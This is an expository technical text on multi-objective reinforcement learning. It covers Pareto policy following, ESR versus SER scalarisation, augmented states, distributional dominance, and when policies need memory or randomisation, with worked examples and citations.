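One test of Pareto Q-learning used Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine trades travel time against treasure value. Ten deterministic policies are Pareto-optimal. A learner that tried ten weighted sums found only the two extreme policies, while the best version of Pareto Q-learning found all ten. The other eight lie below the line between the extremes, so under SER a coin flip between the extremes can dominate each of them. These eight matter only to users who rule out coin flips or judge each run separately.

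### Following a chosen vector

Once the user has picked a vector, the agent still has to find the actions that produce it. Choosing any undominated action at each step isn't enough, because locally undominated choices can add up to a dominated result. When transitions are deterministic, Van Moffaert and Nowé subtract each reward from the target. In one of their undiscounted examples, the target is (2.2, 0.4) and the first action earns (0.2, 0), so the agent then looks for an action that offers (2.0, 0.4).

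Random transitions make this much harder. *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Roijers, Röpke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the user wants (5, 5). The first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One state offers (10, 0) or (4, 4), and the other offers (0, 10) or (4, 4). An agent that looks for the vector closest to (5, 5) chooses (4, 4) in both states, which is worse than (5, 5) on both objectives. To get (5, 5) on average, it has to aim for (10, 0) in one state and (0, 10) in the other.

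In general, the agent must find one vector for each possible next state so that their average matches what is left of the target. With $A$ actions, up to $P$ vectors per action and $X$ possible next states, it has up to $(AP)^X$ combinations to consider at every step. One of the random test problems had only 10 states, 2 actions and 4 possible next states after each action, but its sets contained 19,208 vectors in total, or about 1,900 per state. That gives more than $10^{13}$ combinations for a typical step.

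Roijers, Röpke and colleagues compared two ways to follow a vector. One runs a local search at every step. The other trains a neural network on combinations that the planner recorded while building the sets. On the small problem, ten restarts of the search matched the chosen vector fully, but a run took about 15 seconds. The network took 0.1 seconds and fell short by 0.05 on the worse objective. On a problem with 20 states, the network fell short by 0.04 and the search with ten restarts by 0.32. They tested only two problems, so it is hard to say how well either method would work elsewhere.

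The vectors chosen for different starting states may also be incompatible. In a November 2026 paper, Feinstein and colleagues give an example with two states, A and B, where the action has no effect on the transitions. If we restate their costs as rewards, one action always earns (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, the user could ask for (10, 0) when starting from A and (0, 10) when starting from B. Each is attainable, but the agent must take the first action forever if it starts from A and the second forever if it starts from B. A policy that uses the starting state can do both, but one that uses only the current state and the time step can't, because these don't determine where the run started.

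Feinstein and colleagues therefore work with a set of complete value functions, each listing what one policy achieves from every starting state. This set is the largest solution to a Bellman equation. Unlike in the single-reward case, the equation has other solutions, including the empty set. The paper also proves a separate recursion for the vectors attainable from each state. It combines policies that remember an earlier state, and the proof uses randomisation to replace that memory. Deterministic policies can't replace memory this way, which is why Mifrani found that White's recursion produced vectors that no deterministic policy based on the state and time step could attain.

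### The best fixed rule is hard to find

Restricting the search to deterministic stationary policies avoids the need for memory but makes the search harder to compute. Delgrange and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any such policy meets given targets for the expected rewards, even with two objectives. A fast general method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class NP. Chatterjee and colleagues had already shown NP-completeness for discounted rewards in 2006. If the policy may use randomness and memory, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for any fixed number of objectives.

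The proof turns a number puzzle into an MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a given total. For example, suppose the list is 3, 5, 6 and 10, which add up to 24. The agent enters one of four rooms at random, with probabilities 3/24, 5/24, 6/24 and 10/24, and leaves by the left or right door. The objectives are the probabilities of leaving by each door. To reach (0.5, 0.5), a deterministic policy has to go left in rooms whose numbers add up to 12, but no set of these rooms does. Memory doesn't help, because each run contains only one choice. A stochastic policy can reach (0.5, 0.5) by flipping a fair coin in every room.

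NP-complete problems can still be manageable in practice. Delgrange and colleagues translate the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. One version takes the flow equations for visit counts and adds an on/off switch for each action in each state. Exactly one switch per state is on, and an action's count must be zero if its switch is off. They used a commercial solver to approximate the Pareto fronts of 13 benchmark problems, some with tens of thousands of states. Many had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ deterministic stationary policies, too many to list. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2005) had earlier used mixed-integer programming for problems with several rewards, costs and discount factors.

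It is much easier to find only the deterministic policies that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives. Fairley and colleagues do this for their maintenance problem by putting a price on system failure, adding it to the operating cost and solving an ordinary MDP for each price. They deliberately ignore deterministic policies that a randomised one would dominate, and report that the rest offer enough choice even in problems of moderate size. This is plausible because the policies at neighbouring corners of the front usually differ in only one state, and in a large problem a single state often has little effect on the averages. A user whose preferred trade-off falls between two corners can accept one of them, search for a deterministic policy between them, or randomise in the state where their policies differ.

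## When must a policy take account of the reward already collected?

Two runs can reach the same state after collecting different rewards. If the user judges each run by its own total (expected scalarised returns, ESR) and the utility isn't a weighted sum, the best next action may depend on those earlier rewards. When it does, an agent that sees only the current state loses utility, and choosing actions at random may not recover it.

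Vamplew and Foale show this with a two-step example, presented here without discounting. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. The user's utility is the smaller of the two objectives' total rewards.

An agent that knows its first reward picks the other reward, finishes every run with (4, 4) and gets a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the state can't tell the two cases apart. Suppose it picks (0, 4) with probability $p$. After a first reward of (4, 0), its expected utility is $4p$, because it finishes with (4, 4) if it picks (0, 4) and with (8, 0) otherwise. After a first reward of (0, 4), its expected utility is $4(1-p)$. The average is 2 for every $p$, so knowing the first reward doubles the expected utility.

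The accrued reward is the vector of reward collected so far in a run, and the augmented state is the environment's state together with the accrued reward. Vamplew and Foale credit the term "augmented state" to a 2006 paper by Geibel on reinforcement learning with constraints.

The reward already collected can matter even with a single objective, because its relevance depends on the shape of the utility function. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that should collect a target amount of a resource and no more, so its utility falls with distance from the target. If the target is 5 and the agent can take either 2 units or none, it should take 2 if it already has 3 and none if it already has 5.

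In the workplace example of Mertens and colleagues, a planner assigns workers to toxic tasks and should track the dose that each has already received that month. Their response curve for the monthly total is S-shaped and steepest at a dose of 400. On the last day of the month, a task with a dose of 50 would lower the utility of a worker who stands at 300 by 0.15, but that of a worker who stands at 700 by only 0.002. A planner who maximises this utility therefore gives the task to the worker who has already had far too much. (This is a good reason to look again at the utility function before using it.)

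### The same history under SER and ESR

The 2013 survey by Roijers and colleagues has a similar example, in which the utility is again the smaller of the two objectives. An agent arrives in a state with an accrued reward of (5, 0) or (3, 3), then chooses between final rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). The survey gives no probabilities, so suppose both histories are equally likely and there is no discounting.

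| Policy | ESR | Average return | SER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always (4, 4) | 5.5 | (8, 5.5) | 5.5 |
| Always (0, 5) | 4 | (4, 6.5) | 4 |
| Fair coin | 4.75 | (6, 6) | 6 |
| (0, 5) after (5, 0), and (4, 4) after (3, 3) | 6 | (6, 6) | 6 |
| (4, 4) after (5, 0), and (0, 5) after (3, 3) | 3.5 | (6, 6) | 6 |

Under ESR, the agent should choose (0, 5) after receiving (5, 0), for a total of (5, 5), and (4, 4) after receiving (3, 3), for a total of (7, 7). Its average utility is then 6. If it can't condition on the first reward, it can average at most 5.5, by always choosing (4, 4). Choosing at random doesn't help, because it only averages that 5.5 with the 4 it would get from always choosing (0, 5).

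Under SER, a memoryless policy that flips a fair coin also reaches 6. No policy does better, because the average return depends only on how often the agent takes each action overall, and an even split maximises the smaller of the two average returns. A deterministic agent needs the history only to replace the coin flip in producing that even split. The rule in the last row does the opposite of what makes sense in each run, yet it scores just as well under SER.

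The survey concludes that policies that use the reward history can outperform policies that don't, and it extends this to stochastic policies without distinguishing between ESR and SER. For stochastic policies, the conclusion is true under ESR but not under SER, because every history-dependent policy has the same value vector as some stationary randomised policy.

A deterministic agent can use its history as a source of randomness only if what it records varies between runs. Vamplew and Foale describe an earlier proposal that, under SER, the agent should add up the expected reward of each transition instead of the reward it actually received. In their two-step example, the expected first reward is always (2, 2), so this record is the same in every run. A deterministic agent that relies on it averages (6, 2) or (2, 6), which gives a utility of 2. If it used the actual rewards, it could average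 (4, 4).

### Turning ESR into an ordinary problem

ESR with a known utility is an ordinary one-reward problem in disguise. Suppose that every run ends after $H$ steps, and write $\mathbf{c}_t$ for the accrued reward before step $t$:

$$\mathbf{c}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_k .$$

We can replace the reward vectors with a single scalar reward, $u(\mathbf{c}_H)$, given at the end of the run. The final accrued reward $\mathbf{c}_H$ is the return $\mathbf{G}$, so the expected value of this scalar reward is $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$, which is the ESR score.

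This new problem is an MDP whose states are the augmented states, which include the time step. The environment's state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, and the new accrued reward is the old one plus $\gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t$. The current augmented state and action are therefore enough to predict the next augmented state. The payment depends only on the last augmented state.

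The theorem for one reward therefore applies, so some deterministic policy on the augmented states does at least as well as every other policy, including randomized and history-dependent ones. For example, an agent that has just received (4, 0) can act optimally without randomizing or remembering when or how it earned the 4.

Let $W_t(s, \mathbf{c})$ be the highest expected final utility for an agent that is in state $s$ at step $t$ with accrued reward $\mathbf{c}$. The Bellman equation is

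$$W_H(s,\mathbf{c}) = u(\mathbf{c}), \qquad W_t(s,\mathbf{c}) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,W_{t+1}(s',\ \mathbf{c} + \gamma^t \mathbf{r}) \,\big|\, s, a\,\bigr].$$

The expectation is over the next state $s'$ and the reward $\mathbf{r}$ together. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, derive an extended form of Bellman optimality for ESR that also includes time and accumulated reward. Hayes (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, warns against using the accumulated reward to calculate utility while leaving it out of the state. Leaving it out breaks the Markov property, because the final utility then depends on something the state doesn't contain.

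In their 2018 paper on ESR, Roijers and colleagues illustrate the equation with an agent that has a limited number of steps to gather fish and wood for a feast. At the river, each step of fishing catches a fish with probability 0.1. Walking to the woods takes one step, and each step of gathering there yields a piece of wood with probability 0.9. Grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of pieces of wood, rounded down.

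Suppose the agent is at the river with five steps left. If it already has two fish, it should leave at once. It then has four steps to gather wood, and working backwards gives an expected utility of 1.65. One more step of fishing would leave time for at most three pieces of wood, which is enough for only one fish.

If the agent has no fish, leaving at once guarantees a utility of zero. It should fish for one step, leave if it catches something, and otherwise fish for one more step before leaving. This gives an expected utility of 0.17, the highest it can achieve. The state and the time are the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only these cannot be optimal in both.

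An agent with an additive reward can ignore the rewards it has already collected because they add the same amount to every option. In this example, two fish already collected are worth nothing by themselves, but they make wood much more valuable.

If runs never end, the equation has no last step to start from. If the utility is continuous, the agent can instead plan for a long but finite run. Discounting makes the later rewards so small that ignoring them causes only a small error, which vanishes as the planned run gets longer.

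With other utilities there may be no best policy, even with finitely many states and actions, as Rodriguez-Soto (2026) points out in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. The worker, for example, earns one unit of income a year until retirement and one unit of leisure a year afterwards, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the utility is total discounted income, plus a bonus of 5 if there is any leisure. Retiring after $t$ years is worth $10(1-0.9^t)+5$, so it is always better to work one more year before retiring. But a worker who never retires loses the bonus and gets only 10. The utility can come arbitrarily close to 15, but no policy reaches it.

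### Discounting requires a clock

Vamplew and Foale define the augmented state as the environment's state together with the discounted sum of past rewards, without the time step. Roijers and colleagues (2018) include the time step for runs of fixed length but say the agent can omit it when the horizon is infinite. This is not generally true with discounting, because a reward adds less to the same accrued total the later it arrives.

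Suppose an agent has collected a reward of (2, 0) and is waiting for a delivery that will arrive after a random delay. When it arrives, the agent chooses between (3, 3) and (0, 4), and the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and the utility is again the smaller of the two totals.

| Delivery arrives at | Total with (3, 3) | Utility | Total with (0, 4) | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
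| Step 1 | (4.70, 2.70) | 2.70 | (2, 3.60) | 2 |
| Step 7 | (3.43, 1.43) | 1.43 | (2, 1.91) | 1.91 |

The state and the accrued reward are the same in both rows, but the best choice differs because discounting has more than halved the remaining reward by step 7. The agent can no longer build up much of the second objective, so it should pursue only that objective.

For some utilities, the agent can avoid tracking time by rescaling the accrued reward. If $\mathbf{F}$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, discounted as if the run started there, then for the minimum

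$$u(\mathbf{c} + \gamma^t \mathbf{F}) = \gamma^t\, u\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{c}}{\gamma^t} + \mathbf{F}\right).$$

The factor $\gamma^t$ in front is the same for every action, so in an infinite-horizon problem the best action depends only on the state and the rescaled total $\mathbf{c}/\gamma^t$. In the delivery example, the best rule at every step is to choose (0, 4) when the rescaled total on the first objective is above 3. This total is 2.2 at step 1 and 4.2 at step 7. If the utility has a fixed scale, such as a bonus for reaching a total of 5 on both objectives and a larger one for reaching 10, the agent generally has to track the time as well as the total.

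### How large the augmented problem gets

The 2013 survey warns that augmenting the state to convert a problem with a nonlinear utility into an ordinary MDP can enlarge the state space so much that the problem becomes intractable.

Discounting greatly increases the number of possible reward totals. Suppose each step gives a reward of (3, 0) or (0, 3), partly at random. Without discounting, only the number of rewards of each kind matters, so there are 21 possible totals after 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the order matters too, so there are more than a million.

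A planner can often reduce the number by storing only what the utility needs. For the minimum of two objectives,

$$\min(c_1, c_2) = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2} - \frac{|c_1 - c_2|}{2}.$$

The first term is a weighted sum, so the agent can receive it as an ordinary reward at each step. Only the second term depends on the reward already collected, and only through the gap between the objectives. The planner can therefore track this gap, a single number, instead of the accrued vector, and subtract half the final gap at the end of the run.

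Rounding further reduces the number of possible values. In the same example, the gap after 20 steps lies between about −26 and 26. If the planner rounds the gap to the nearest 0.01 after each step, it has about 5,300 possible values instead of more than a million. Twenty roundings change the gap by at most 0.1 in total, so they change any policy's utility by at most 0.05. There is no such guarantee for a utility with a jump, because a small rounding error can move a run from one side of the jump to the other.

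### When the agent can ignore the accrued reward

If the objectives are combined in a weighted sum, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP and the agent never needs to know the reward it has already collected. It also doesn't need to track this reward if it can work it out from the current state. Vamplew and Foale give two cases in which the accrued reward is the same whenever the agent reaches a given state. One is a problem where only the last step gives a reward, so the accrued reward is zero at every decision.

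The other case is a deterministic environment. If the agent knows where it starts and nothing is random, it can plan the whole run in advance as a sequence of actions. But it may need to keep track of time to follow the sequence, because the same state can recur with a different total reward. In White's one-state problem, an agent whose utility is the smaller of its two total rewards gets 10 from the best deterministic rule that ignores time. It can get 15 if it switches between the first two actions in a suitable order.

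In a random environment, the state may already include the reward collected so far. For example, a trader whose only objective is profit doesn't need a separate record of past profits if the state includes the current bank balance. Mertens and colleagues note that memory can always be encoded into the state, and the augmented state is one way to do this. A designer who chooses the states well may therefore never notice that the policy depends on past rewards.

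Sometimes the agent needs only a rough record of the reward it has collected. If the total on one objective is so far ahead that the rest of the run can't close the gap, the other total will be the minimum. From then on, the agent only needs to know which total is lower, and it can maximise that objective as in an ordinary MDP.

### Which policies to keep when the utility is unknown

A planner who knows the user's utility can solve the augmented problem and return one policy. If the utility is unknown, the planner must offer a set of policies, and the Pareto front of average returns is the wrong set under ESR.

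It would leave out the commuter's bus, for example, which was the best trip under ESR when utility was the smaller of the two objectives, even though the ride app's average dominates the bus's. Users who like risk can also prefer a policy with a dominated average. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, compare two lotteries for a user whose utility is the sum of the squares of the two objectives. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chance. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first lottery's average of (3, 3) dominates the second's average of (1.9, 2.9). Under ESR, however, the first scores 19 and the second scores 19.4, because the second has a small chance of a very large reward.

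Hayes and colleagues therefore compare the whole distributions of returns. For a policy with return $\mathbf{G}$, let

$$F(\mathbf{v}) = \Pr(G_1 \le v_1 \text{ and } G_2 \le v_2)$$

be the probability that neither objective exceeds its threshold. In the test that they use in practice, one policy ESR-dominates another if its $F$ is at least as low at every pair of thresholds and lower at some pair. The ESR set consists of the policies that no other policy dominates in this sense.

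In one of their experiments, a traveller has to choose among five invented vaccines, with safety and effectiveness each rated from 0 to 5. Two of the vaccines are in the ESR set:

| Vaccine | Possible results (safety, effectiveness) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 0) 5%, (2, 1) 5%, (3, 2) 10%, (4, 2) 80% | (3.7, 1.85) |
| 3 | (1, 0) 10%, (1, 3) 10%, (3, 4) 20%, (5, 4) 60% | (3.8, 3.5) |

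Vaccine 3 is better on both averages, so it would be the only vaccine on a Pareto front of averages. But in a fifth of cases its safety rating is only 1, while Vaccine 1's never falls below 2. A traveller who mainly fears severe side effects may reasonably prefer Vaccine 1, so a doctor who doesn't yet know the traveller's priorities should offer both.

Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, use a slightly stricter test called distributional dominance, which also requires a strictly better distribution for at least one objective considered alone. Their distributional undominated set contains every policy that no other policy dominates in this sense. They prove that if one policy dominates another in this sense, its average return also Pareto-dominates the other's, so the set includes the whole Pareto front.

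They also define a smaller set, the convex distributional undominated set, which leaves out any policy that a mixture of others dominates. The user doesn't have to run the mixture. If the mixture has a higher expected utility than the discarded policy, so does at least one policy in it, because the mixture's expected utility is an average of its policies' expected utilities and can't exceed the largest of them.

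Both sets can be much larger than the Pareto front. Röpke and colleagues generated random problems of three sizes and pruned the learned policies in different ways. In the smallest problems, with 5 states and 3 steps, the distributional undominated set had 13 policies on average, and 40% of them were on the Pareto front. In the largest problems, with 15 states and 7 steps, it had 639 policies; 53% were in the convex set and only 3% were on the Pareto front. The learning algorithm had already merged similar distributions to keep the sets manageable.

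Despite their size, these sets can leave out the best policy for a user who wants a balance. The theorems in both papers assume that an extra unit of one objective is worth no more when the other objective is high than when it is low:

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial v_1\, \partial v_2} \le 0 .$$

This holds if the objectives can replace each other. It doesn't hold for the minimum, where more of one objective is useless without more of the other. It doesn't hold for the product either, although Röpke and colleagues use it in the medical example that motivates their approach.

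Suppose fair coin A gives (3, 0) or (0, 3), and fair coin B gives (2, 2) or (0, 0). A's $F$ is never higher than B's and is sometimes lower. A is also better on each objective separately, since it gives 3 or 0 instead of 2 or 0. Both tests therefore discard B, even though the expected minimum of the two objectives is 1 under B and 0 under A.

Hayes and colleagues define ESR dominance by a condition that must hold for every utility that increases with the objectives, then treat the comparison of $F$ as equivalent. The two conditions are equivalent for one objective but not for two, because a low probability that both totals are small doesn't imply a high probability that both are large. They leave utilities with a positive cross-derivative to future work.

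For the minimum, the planner should compare the probabilities that both objectives exceed a threshold. If returns are never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(G_1, G_2)] = \int_0^\infty \Pr(G_1 > z \text{ and } G_2 > z)\, dz ,$$

so a policy that is at least as likely to exceed every pair of thresholds is at least as good for this user. The coin between (2, 2) and (0, 0) survives this test, because it exceeds 1 on both objectives half the time and the other coin never does.

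A planner who knows only that more of each objective is better needs a stricter test than distributional dominance for discarding policies. Call a set of returns upward-closed if, whenever it contains a return, it also contains every return at least as good on both objectives. The planner can safely discard a policy if another is at least as likely to produce a return in every upward-closed set, because the returns whose utility exceeds any given level always form such a set. This test keeps every policy that distributional dominance keeps, and often keeps others too.

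## When is a coin without memory not enough?

A stationary randomised policy, which flips a fresh coin at every step, can match the value vector of any other policy if all objectives are discounted sums with the same discount factor. It can do much worse if the user cares about long-run averages, objectives with different discount factors, or the chance of meeting a deadline, even when the user judges policies only by expected values. In these settings the agent also needs some memory, even if only of the current time step.

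### Long-run averages

For a system that should run indefinitely, such as a computer network or a warehouse, planners often use the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The rewards from any finite number of early steps do not affect this average.

*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek et al., 2014) gives an example with the same structure as the worker's irreversible choice of when to retire. A worker who never retires averages (1, 0) on income and leisure. A worker who retires after forty years averages (0, 1), because a finite number of working years doesn't affect an average over an infinite horizon.

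Now suppose the worker retires each year with some fixed probability $p$. If $p$ is above zero, however small, the worker is certain to retire eventually, after $1/p$ years on average, so the long-run average is (0, 1). If $p$ is zero, the long-run average is (1, 0). No stationary policy can reach a point between these two, and neither can a deterministic policy, even with memory, because under it the worker retires in a particular year or never.

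To get (0.5, 0.5) on average, the worker can flip one fair coin at the start and stick to the result. This takes both a coin and a memory of how it landed. The worker could also use a calendar as the memory, retiring with probability one half in the first year and probability zero in every later year. If either the coin or the memory is missing, the worker can't get within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5) on both objectives.

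With discounting, a coin without memory is enough for the same worker. The expected income $V_1$ satisfies $V_1 = (1-p)(1+\gamma V_1)$, and an even split between never retiring and retiring at once requires half the maximum income, $V_1 = \tfrac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9 this is the same 1/11 as before, and it falls to 1/101 at 0.99 and 1/1001 at 0.999. As the discount factor approaches 1, the required probability shrinks to zero, but a worker with $p = 0$ never retires. Keeping $p$ fixed at 1/11 doesn't work either, because the worker then gets half the maximum income at 0.9 but only 9% of it at 0.99 and 1% at 0.999.

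Brázdil and colleagues prove that one bit of memory is always enough for expected long-run averages if the agent may update that bit at random. The bit records which of two stationary randomised policies the agent is following. Under the first, the agent travels to a part of the state space where it can stay for ever, choosing among such parts with suitable probabilities. At some point it switches at random to the second, under which it never leaves that part and takes each action there with the right frequency. If the memory may change only in response to what the agent observes, the agent may need more than one bit, but a finite amount is still enough.

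The two modes also explain why the discounted flow equations don't apply directly to long-run averages. Discounted visit counts cover the journey and the stay together, while a long-run average ignores the journey. So Brázdil and colleagues count the two separately and link them with equations that require the total frequency of the actions in each part to equal the probability of settling there. The result is a linear program solvable in polynomial time. It replaced a method from a 2007 paper in which Chatterjee, one of the co-authors, had wrongly claimed that policies without memory could come arbitrarily close to every trade-off.

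Many problems don't have this difficulty. Luo and Pappas proved that stationary randomised policies are enough for average costs, assuming that under every stationary policy there is only one set of states that the agent keeps returning to. The worker's problem breaks this assumption because, under "never retire", someone who starts out working and someone who starts out retired never reach the same state.

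### Objectives with different discount factors

Objectives can have different discount factors for ordinary reasons. *Mixed Criteria*, by Feinberg and Shwartz, describes a manufacturer whose production costs fall at one rate as the workforce gains experience, while component prices fall at another. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, by Li and Czarnecki (2019), points out that most work on multi-objective reinforcement learning assumes the same discount factor for every objective.

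Suppose an MDP has one state and two actions, which give rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the discount factors are 0.5 for the first objective and 0.9 for the second. A stationary policy that takes the first action with probability $p$ has the value vector $(2p,\ 10(1-p))$, so a fair coin gives (1, 5). Taking the first action once and the second at every later step gives (1, 9).

The sequence does much better because the first step carries half the total weight of the impatient objective but only a tenth of the weight of the patient one. A stationary coin gives the first action the same share of both weights, so it cannot use this difference.

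With a shared discount factor, a user with a weighted sum needs only a fixed rule. Here, even that user needs a clock. Suppose the first objective has weight $w$ and the second has weight 1. At step $t$, counting from zero, the first action is worth $w \cdot 0.5^t$ and the second is worth $0.9^t$, so the first is better as long as

$$w \left(\tfrac{5}{9}\right)^t > 1 .$$

The best policy therefore takes the first action for some number of steps and then switches permanently to the second. Switching after 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps gives (0, 10), (1, 9), (1.5, 8.1) or (1.75, 7.29), and the sequence continues forever, so the achievable set has infinitely many corners. With a weight of 2 on the first objective and 1 on the second, switching after two steps is best and gives a total of 11.1, while no stationary policy, deterministic or stochastic, gets more than 10.

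Feinberg and Shwartz (1994), in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, prove that this pattern holds generally for sums of rewards with different discount factors. Even with finitely many states and actions, there may be no stationary policy, randomised or not, that comes close to the best. But these finite problems always have an optimal policy that is deterministic, depends only on the state and the time step, and stops changing after a finite number of steps. In the example, the impatient objective's relative weight is multiplied by 5/9 at every step. Eventually the weight is too small to outweigh any difference on the patient objective, so the impatient objective can only break ties.

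The agent must keep measuring time from the original start. If it reset the clock at every step and planned as though the run had just begun, the first action would always seem better. With a weight of 2, it would take that action forever and get a total of 4 instead of 11.1.

To reach a point between two corners, the agent still needs to randomise, but only briefly. For (1.25, 8.55), it takes the first action once, flips a fair coin to choose between the two actions at the second step, and takes the second action from then on. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, the follow-up from 1995, proves that problems with constraints or several criteria need only policies that are random and time-dependent at first, then deterministic and stationary. With constraints, randomisation adds at most as many actions in total as there are constraints.

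Combining a discounted reward with a long-run average is harder because, as Feinberg and Shwartz note, there may be no best policy. Suppose the worker's utility is discounted income plus five times average long-run leisure. Working one more year before retiring always adds income and leaves average long-run leisure unchanged, but never retiring reduces that leisure to zero. A worker who accepts a nearly optimal result can pick a late enough retirement date.

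### Targets that a run may or may not meet

An average may not describe what any single user experiences. Brázdil and colleagues imagine a file server that gives each user a 20% chance of downloading at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of downloading at 20. The average is 416, which no user gets. A user may care more about the probability of getting more than 1,500. This probability is the expected value of a payoff that is 1 if the run meets the target and 0 otherwise, so it can also be an objective. However, this payoff isn't a sum of rewards over the steps of the original problem, and the agent may need memory to maximise it.

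How much memory a policy needs depends on the target. Suppose the worker can return from retirement, but each switch between work and retirement takes a year that earns no reward on either objective. To guarantee a long-run average of at least 0.5 on both objectives in the same run, the worker can work for one year and rest for one, then work for two and rest for two, and so on. The switches become rarer, so the share of wasted years falls to zero. This plan uses no coin flips, but it needs unbounded memory because the worker has to count ever longer periods.

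A policy with finite memory always misses this target, because it either keeps changing status and wastes a fixed share of the years or eventually stays in one status forever. But it can come close. A worker who changes status with a probability of 1% each year, regardless of the past, averages 0.495 on both objectives. Brázdil and colleagues prove that, in general, if some policy meets a set of long-run targets with a given probability, then for any reduction in those targets, however small, a stationary randomised policy meets the reduced targets with at least the same probability.

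This is the reverse of the result for expected averages, where the worker who couldn't return from retirement could reach (0.5, 0.5) with one bit of memory but could get nowhere near it without memory. That worker can't reach 0.5 on both objectives in the same run with any amount of memory.

A target can make both memory and randomness necessary even when there is only one reward. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2017), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an investor who maximises expected long-run profit while keeping it non-negative with a probability of at least 95%. Suppose a safe fund pays 1 a year for ever. At any time the investor can move the money irreversibly into a venture that is equally likely to pay 10 a year for ever or lose 2 a year for ever. The venture is worth 4 a year on average but loses money half the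 time, so the investor may enter it with a probability of at most 10%. An investor who flips a coin once, enters with a probability of 10% and otherwise remembers to stay out has an expected profit of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$ a year. An investor without memory who enters with any positive probability each year will eventually enter with certainty, and so has a 50% chance of a loss. This investor can therefore use only the safe fund, which pays 1. The same is true of an investor who has memory but no coin, because any plan to enter is then certain to be carried out.

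In an example from Main and Randour, a commuter also needs both randomness and memory. During a train strike, the commuter wants to arrive at work within 40 time units and keep the average travel time low. Cycling takes 30 time units. Each attempt to take the train takes 5, after which the train leaves with probability 1/4 and arrives 5 time units later. Otherwise, the commuter is back at home.

Since nothing at home changes between attempts, a deterministic policy only determines how many times the commuter tries the train before cycling. If the commuter cycles after $n$ failed attempts, the average time is $25 + 5\,(3/4)^n$. Someone who cycles after two failures arrives after 40 time units, just in time. After three failures, cycling would take until 45, which is too late, so the commuter might as well keep trying the train.

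| Policy | On time | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle at once | 100% | 30 |
| Try the train twice, then cycle | 100% | 27.8 |
| Try the train until it leaves | 86.7% | 25 |
| Even mixture of the previous two | 93.3% | 26.4 |
| At home, always choose the train with probability 6/7 | 86.7% | 27 |

The coin without memory, shown in the last row, is 2 time units slower than always trying the train and no more punctual, because the commuter often starts cycling when it is already too late to arrive on time. No memoryless coin with an average below 27 is on time in more than 87% of cases. A memoryless coin that is on time in 90% of cases averages about 28.1, which is slower than trying the train twice and then cycling, a plan that is never late.

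The commuter can wait to flip the mixture's coin until two attempts at the train have failed, because both plans begin with those attempts. Both fail on 56% of mornings, and the coin then decides whether the commuter cycles or keeps trying the train until it leaves. The commuter therefore randomises at most once. *A Single Dice Roll to Satisfy All Goals* (Main and Randour, 2024) shows more generally that, with $k$ objectives whose expectations are always finite, an agent never has to randomise more than $k$ times in a run.

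The policy needs memory here because the chance of being on time depends on how much time has already passed, just as under ESR the best action can depend on the reward already collected. It uses the coin to balance this chance against the average time. If the state included the number of failed attempts, a stationary randomised policy would be enough again.

### Several timescales at once

Some users care about several timescales at once, such as an employer who must limit workers' daily, monthly and long-term exposure to toxic substances. Mertens and colleagues simulated an employer who assigns three workers to three tasks each day for 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. A worker's dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill level, plus random noise.

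Each worker adds between 0 and 1 to each utility. The daily utility drops steeply around a dose of 25, and the monthly one around 400. Mertens and colleagues trained one algorithm on the daily utility, one on the monthly utility under ESR and one on the monthly utility under SER. A fourth algorithm, an evolutionary search, maximised the product of all three objectives. They ran each algorithm with three random seeds.

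The four algorithms learned different schedules. The daily algorithm kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. The ESR one rotated them so that everyone's monthly dose stayed near 400, although some daily doses went over the limit. The SER one protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third. The combined one put the third worker on the most toxic task even more often. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, and might not notice this if it looked at only one timescale.

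The utilities are simple enough to check by hand. Without the noise, two fixed schedules score as follows:

| Who does the most toxic task | Monthly doses | Daily utility | Monthly utility | Product of all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most skilled worker | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Least skilled worker | 188, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |

The second worker does the middle task in the first row, and the most skilled worker does it in the second row. The noise lowers these scores somewhat but doesn't change their order.

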